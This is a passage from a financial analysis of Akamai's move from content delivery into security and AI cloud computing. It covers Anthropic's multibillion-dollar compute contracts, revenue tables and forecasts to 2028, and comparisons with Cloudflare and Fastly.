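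Giving the discount as a warrant also suits Akamai better than lowering the price. A 1.4% price cut would have cost it about $168 million in revenue over seven years, starting when its cash will be tight. The warrant uses none of Akamai's cash and costs its shareholders money only if the share price rises.

But the discount is larger relative to the contract's profit. In the earlier worked example, the contract's value exceeded the cost of its equipment by $0.4 billion, and a first step worth $168 million would take roughly two fifths of that. Akamai's shareholders therefore have good reason to ask what the warrant cost them, even if it does little to inflate demand.

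Emarketer analyst Jacob Bourne told Reuters that the potential stake could be seen as a "vote of confidence" in lasting demand for AI cloud services, KSL reported. The commitment to spend $11.6 billion may show such confidence, but the warrant hardly does, because Anthropic can let it expire and lose nothing.

Circular financing is a bigger concern with Google, Amazon and Micron, which invest in Anthropic and also supply it. Some of the money Anthropic spends on Akamai's servers may have come from them, but Anthropic's own revenue easily covers this bill.

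## Akamai's move from content delivery to AI cloud

In 2023, before Anthropic became a customer, security overtook content delivery as Akamai's main business. It now brings in more than half of the company's revenue. Cloud Infrastructure Services (CIS), the business that will serve Anthropic, brought in about a tenth of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Akamai's forecasts imply that its share will be more than a fifth in 2027.

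### How content delivery makes money, and why it shrank

A content delivery network (CDN) charges mainly for traffic. A video service typically commits to a minimum volume and pays an agreed price per gigabyte, or a price based on its busiest periods. Large customers often split their traffic among several networks and send more to the cheapest. The Next Web called the business a commodity, and customers usually expect a lower price each time they renew.

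Revenue from a customer therefore grows only if the rise in its traffic more than makes up for the lower price. When the price falls by 20%, revenue stays the same if traffic grows by 25% and drops by 12% if traffic grows by only 10%.

The largest customers can also stop paying a CDN for most of their traffic by building their own networks. Netflix, which used to buy delivery from Akamai, announced its own network in 2012 and placed servers inside internet providers' buildings. Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta also built networks. Doing so makes sense only for companies with an enormous amount of traffic, which are the customers a CDN most wants to keep.

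When Akamai updated its forecast for 2024, McGowan cited slower traffic growth across the industry and cost-cutting by a large social media customer. Delivery revenue fell by 15% that year, and by 18% in the fourth quarter.

The decline in delivery revenue slowed to 5% in 2025, probably in part because Akamai bought some customer contracts from Edgio, a competing CDN that filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. In February 2026, Akamai forecast another mid-single-digit decline for the year, according to VectorShift.

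### How security became the largest business

Security was a natural second product for a CDN. Requests to a customer's website already pass through Akamai's servers, where Akamai can inspect them and block attacks. A large network can also absorb a flood of fake requests that would overwhelm a single website. Customers generally pay for this protection by subscription, so its price doesn't fall when the price of delivering a gigabyte does.

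In the fourth quarter of 2022, delivery still brought in slightly more than security, $415 million against $400 million. A year later, security brought in $471 million and delivery $389 million, according to Zacks' *Akamai AKAM Q4 Earnings Beat Estimates on Higher Revenues*.

The table uses the categories in which Akamai (2026) reported its 2025 results. The 2023 figures are calculated from the growth rates for 2024.

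| Year | Security | Delivery | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $1.76 billion | about $1.55 billion | about $0.50 billion |
| 2024 | $2.04 billion | $1.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| 2025 | $2.24 billion | $1.26 billion | $0.71 billion |

Over two years, Akamai's annual revenue fell by about $290 million in delivery and rose by about $480 million in security. Some of the fastest growth came from two security products that have little to do with website visitors. Guardicore Segmentation stops an intruder from moving between machines inside a company's network, and API Security protects the connections through which programs exchange data. Together they brought in $293 million in 2025, 43% more than in 2024.

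### Linode and the Inference Cloud

Akamai entered general cloud computing in 2022, when it bought Linode for $900 million. Linode had rented virtual machines to software developers since 2003, at simple monthly prices often lower than those of the big cloud companies. The purchase gave Akamai a working cloud service with existing customers, but it was small compared with Amazon's or Google's. Akamai then expanded, and says it offered cloud services from 41 data centers by March 2026.

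Linode's computing and storage products are still the basis of CIS. The category also includes EdgeWorkers, which runs customers' small programs on Akamai's delivery servers, and other companies' software that runs on Akamai's cloud.

Until the end of 2025, Akamai counted CIS as part of a larger category called cloud computing. CIS brought in $314 million of that category's $708 million in 2025 and accounted for all of its growth, since revenue from the rest fell about 1% to $394 million. When Akamai separated CIS in 2026, it combined the rest with delivery. Older articles can therefore give a cloud revenue figure more than twice that of CIS, the business that will serve Anthropic.

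Akamai launched its Inference Cloud in October 2025. Customers use the service to rent Nvidia GPUs for running trained AI models, and Akamai (2025) presented it as a way to bring AI closer to users. VectorShift reported that the service sold out during its test period. In March 2026, Akamai (2026) announced that it had bought thousands of Nvidia Blackwell GPUs to expand its cloud.

Later that month, Akamai (2026) introduced software that chooses where to run each AI request based on speed, cost and response time. It can use small sites near users, regional sites or large data centers. Akamai advertised the system as covering 4,400 locations, though only a few have GPUs.

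Most of the customers Akamai describes are small. On its August earnings call, Akamai (2026) mentioned a patent-search company in Singapore that moved its AI models from a big cloud provider. Leighton said the move improved performance by 30% and cut infrastructure costs by 20%. He also mentioned an Indian software company that will spend $12 million on generating images, about a thousandth of the value of the September contract.

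### Large cloud customers before September

Besides Anthropic's May contract, Akamai had announced three large cloud commitments by August 2026.

| Announced | Customer | Commitment | What Akamai supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | One of the world's largest technology companies | Over $100 million, several years | General cloud services, with no mention of GPUs |
| February 2026 | A major US technology company | $200 million, 4 years | Several thousand Nvidia GPUs, plus other cloud services |
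| August 2026 | A US technology company developing robots | Over $600 million, 4 years | GPUs |

The 2025 customer uses Akamai's cloud to support its own services around the world. Akamai (2025) said it would run the customer's containers with Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers, and would distribute and protect the customer's traffic. Of the three, this deal is the closest to Akamai's old business, because the customer wanted fast responses in many countries with security included.

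The $200 million cluster uses Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a cheaper GPU than those in the largest systems for training AI models. In its August press release, Akamai said only that the robotics customer was buying cloud infrastructure services, but McGowan called the agreement a "GPU services deal" on the earnings call. Akamai expected the deal to bring in little revenue in 2026 and steadily more through 2027.

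GPUs account for at least $800 million of the more than $2.8 billion in commitments that Akamai had signed in 2026 by August. The hardware for the May contract is undisclosed. With the September contract, CPUs now make up at least 80% of the year's commitments.

In August, McGowan also said that take-or-pay commitments backed Akamai's large cloud contracts. He said this seven weeks before Akamai announced the September contract and did not discuss any specific customer, but his remark makes it more likely that Anthropic's contract includes such a commitment.

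### The revenue mix in 2026

Akamai's revenue is changing much more slowly than its list of signed contracts.

| Business | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | $568 million | $622 million | 55% |
| Delivery and other cloud applications | $405 million | $391 million | 35% |
| Cloud Infrastructure Services | $81 million | $109 million | 10% |
| **Total** | **$1,055 million** | **$1,122 million** | **100%** |

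The table combines delivery with other cloud applications, which made up about 24% of that category in 2025. If their share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, delivery alone brought in about $300 million that quarter, or 27% of revenue.

CIS's quarterly revenue grew by 34% over the year, from $81 million to $109 million, but nearly half of that increase came in the last quarter of 2025, when revenue reached $94 million. A shortage of equipment may explain part of the slowdown that followed, because Akamai had sold all its GPU capacity by August. It planned to spend up to $500 million on more GPUs, partly for the robotics customer and partly for customers it had not yet signed.

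### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Lincoln reported that Akamai expects its total revenue to grow by 17% to 22% in 2027, excluding changes in exchange rates, with CIS bringing in $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion. Total revenue would then be about $5.2 billion to $5.4 billion, with 21% to 24% of it from CIS.

Almost nine tenths of Akamai's planned growth would come from CIS, its cloud business. CIS will probably bring in about $440 million in 2026, based on Akamai's August forecast minus the $30 million that later moved into 2027. The planned increase in CIS revenue is therefore about $660 million to $860 million.

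In August, before the September contract, Akamai expected its total revenue to grow by a percentage in the low teens in 2027. The midpoint of its new forecast is about seven percentage points higher, or roughly $300 million in additional revenue. That is more than twice what Anthropic's new capacity could bring in that year if it started in December.

Akamai forecasts total revenue of more than $7 billion in 2028. The next table shows an estimate of how close its existing businesses and signed contracts would bring it to that figure.

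| Source of revenue | 2026 | 2028 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | $2.45 billion | $2.91 billion | Grows 9% a year |
| Delivery and other cloud applications | $1.57 billion | $1.45 billion | Shrinks 4% a year |
| CIS, apart from the large 2026 contracts | $0.44 billion | $0.69 billion | Grows 25% a year |
| The 2026 contracts | Very little | $1.37–1.79 billion | September contract averages half to three quarters of capacity, and the others run in full |
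| **Total** | **$4.46 billion** | **$6.42–6.84 billion** | |

The total falls $160 million to $580 million short of $7 billion. The robotics contract is worth about $150 million a year, so one to four more contracts of that size could fill the gap, and faster growth in security could also help. The forecast is therefore plausible, but Akamai still has to find some of the revenue.

### How large Anthropic could become

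On the same assumptions, Anthropic would pay Akamai $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion in 2028 under its two contracts, or 16% to 21% of Akamai's $7 billion in revenue. In 2029, with both contracts at full capacity, Anthropic would pay about $1.9 billion. If Akamai's other revenue didn't grow, its total revenue that year would be between $7.4 billion and $7.8 billion, and Anthropic's share would be about a quarter.

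Akamai's forecast leaves out the $9 billion expansion. If Anthropic also bought all of it, its payments to Akamai would rise to about $3.2 billion a year at full capacity and make up more than a third of Akamai's revenue.

Security would still be Akamai's largest business in 2028, with about 42% of revenue. CIS would have about 38% if it supplied all the additional revenue needed to reach $7 billion. The two would be about the same size in 2029, but CIS would be clearly larger if Anthropic took the expansion.

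### An AI cloud company, or a security company with one large tenant?

The Next Web asked in May whether a single customer's commitment made Akamai a different company or only a riskier one. That question matters more now because the September contract is more than six times as large as the one in May.

The case that Akamai has become an AI cloud company rests mainly on how it uses its money. In the fourth quarter of 2026, it expects to spend more than twice its quarterly revenue on equipment, mostly for the cloud. In August it paused its share buybacks to free up cash for CIS. Its commitments for the year total about $14.4 billion, more than three times its annual revenue.

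Akamai has AI customers besides Anthropic. Two large technology companies have ordered GPUs, and smaller customers had bought the rest of its GPU capacity by August. Akamai's plan to buy more GPUs before finding customers for all of them is particularly good evidence that it is building for more than one customer.

The case against calling Akamai an AI cloud provider is that it still earns nine tenths of its revenue from other businesses, and Anthropic accounts for about 93% of its new cloud commitments. Without Anthropic, the estimates above would give Akamai about $5.3 billion of revenue in 2028, 18% of it from CIS. CIS would still be growing fast, but few people would describe the company that way.

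The September contract is also weak evidence that other AI companies want Akamai's particular kind of cloud, because most of the work Anthropic will probably run on it doesn't need thousands of small sites. Another company with enough money, equipment and space could have done the job.

Akamai's plans support parts of both views. The company is preparing for more deals worth several hundred million dollars, but not for more multibillion-dollar ones. The simplest explanation is caution, since one such deal could change a year's results and nobody can predict when a customer will sign. Akamai would also probably have to borrow more to build for another customer of Anthropic's size.

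The choice still suggests that Akamai sees the September contract as exceptional. Its typical large customer would be more like the robotics company, and its cloud business could grow well with such customers without another contract like Anthropic's. If Akamai were confident that more multibillion-dollar orders were coming soon, it would need to reserve space and power for them early.

Akamai's security business also remains healthy. In August, Leighton said CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, had switched to Akamai for web security and content delivery. He also said customers were buying more protection because new AI models could expose weaknesses in their software. AI can therefore help Akamai grow even if it doesn't rent out any additional servers.

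Akamai's shares jumped by 27% in May because of an AI contract, so Moadel exaggerated in writing in September that Wall Street had never thought of Akamai as an AI infrastructure company. But investors had good reason to hesitate. At the end of 2026, Akamai is still a security and delivery company, though it has committed most of its new investment to AI computing. If it fulfills its contracts, cloud computing will be as important to it as security by about 2029. It will be a broad AI cloud business only if customers other than Anthropic provide much more of the revenue.

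### What Cloudflare and Fastly did

Cloudflare and Fastly also started with content delivery and moved into security and computing, but they built their computing services differently.

Cloudflare began in 2010, and its free or cheap plans attracted many small websites. In 2017 it introduced Workers, which runs customers' code across its network. Each server runs many customers' programs, each in an isolate, a compartment even lighter than a container. An isolate starts within milliseconds but has little memory and can't run every kind of software. Cloudflare added GPUs for AI models in 2023 and containers in 2025, so it can also run code written by agents.

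Cloudflare charges mainly for what customers use, and it can reassign a machine to another customer moments later. It doesn't have to build a large block of servers for one company before it earns anything, but it also has no guarantee that customers will use the machines it adds. Its revenue was about $2.2 billion in 2025, roughly half of Akamai's, and was growing by around 30% a year, compared with 5% for Akamai. This suggests that a delivery network can grow quickly without a multibillion-dollar customer, though Cloudflare started from a smaller base and had less old delivery revenue to lose.

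Fastly is much smaller, with revenue of about $0.6 billion in 2025. It concentrated on large websites that need to update their content quickly, bought the security company Signal Sciences in 2020, and lets customers run code on its servers. Its main AI product in 2024 stored answers from AI models so that customers could reuse them for similar questions. This reduced the computing customers needed, rather than supplying more as Akamai's contract with Anthropic does.

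Fastly also lost much of a large customer's business when TikTok's owner, ByteDance, moved traffic elsewhere during a political dispute over TikTok in the US. ByteDance had provided about 12% of Fastly's revenue in the first half of 2020. Fastly cut its forecast, and its shares fell by more than a quarter in a day. Anthropic could provide twice as large a share of Akamai's revenue. Its seven-year commitment protects Akamai much better than ByteDance's delivery contract protected Fastly, but Akamai will also have billions of dollars of equipment bought for one customer.
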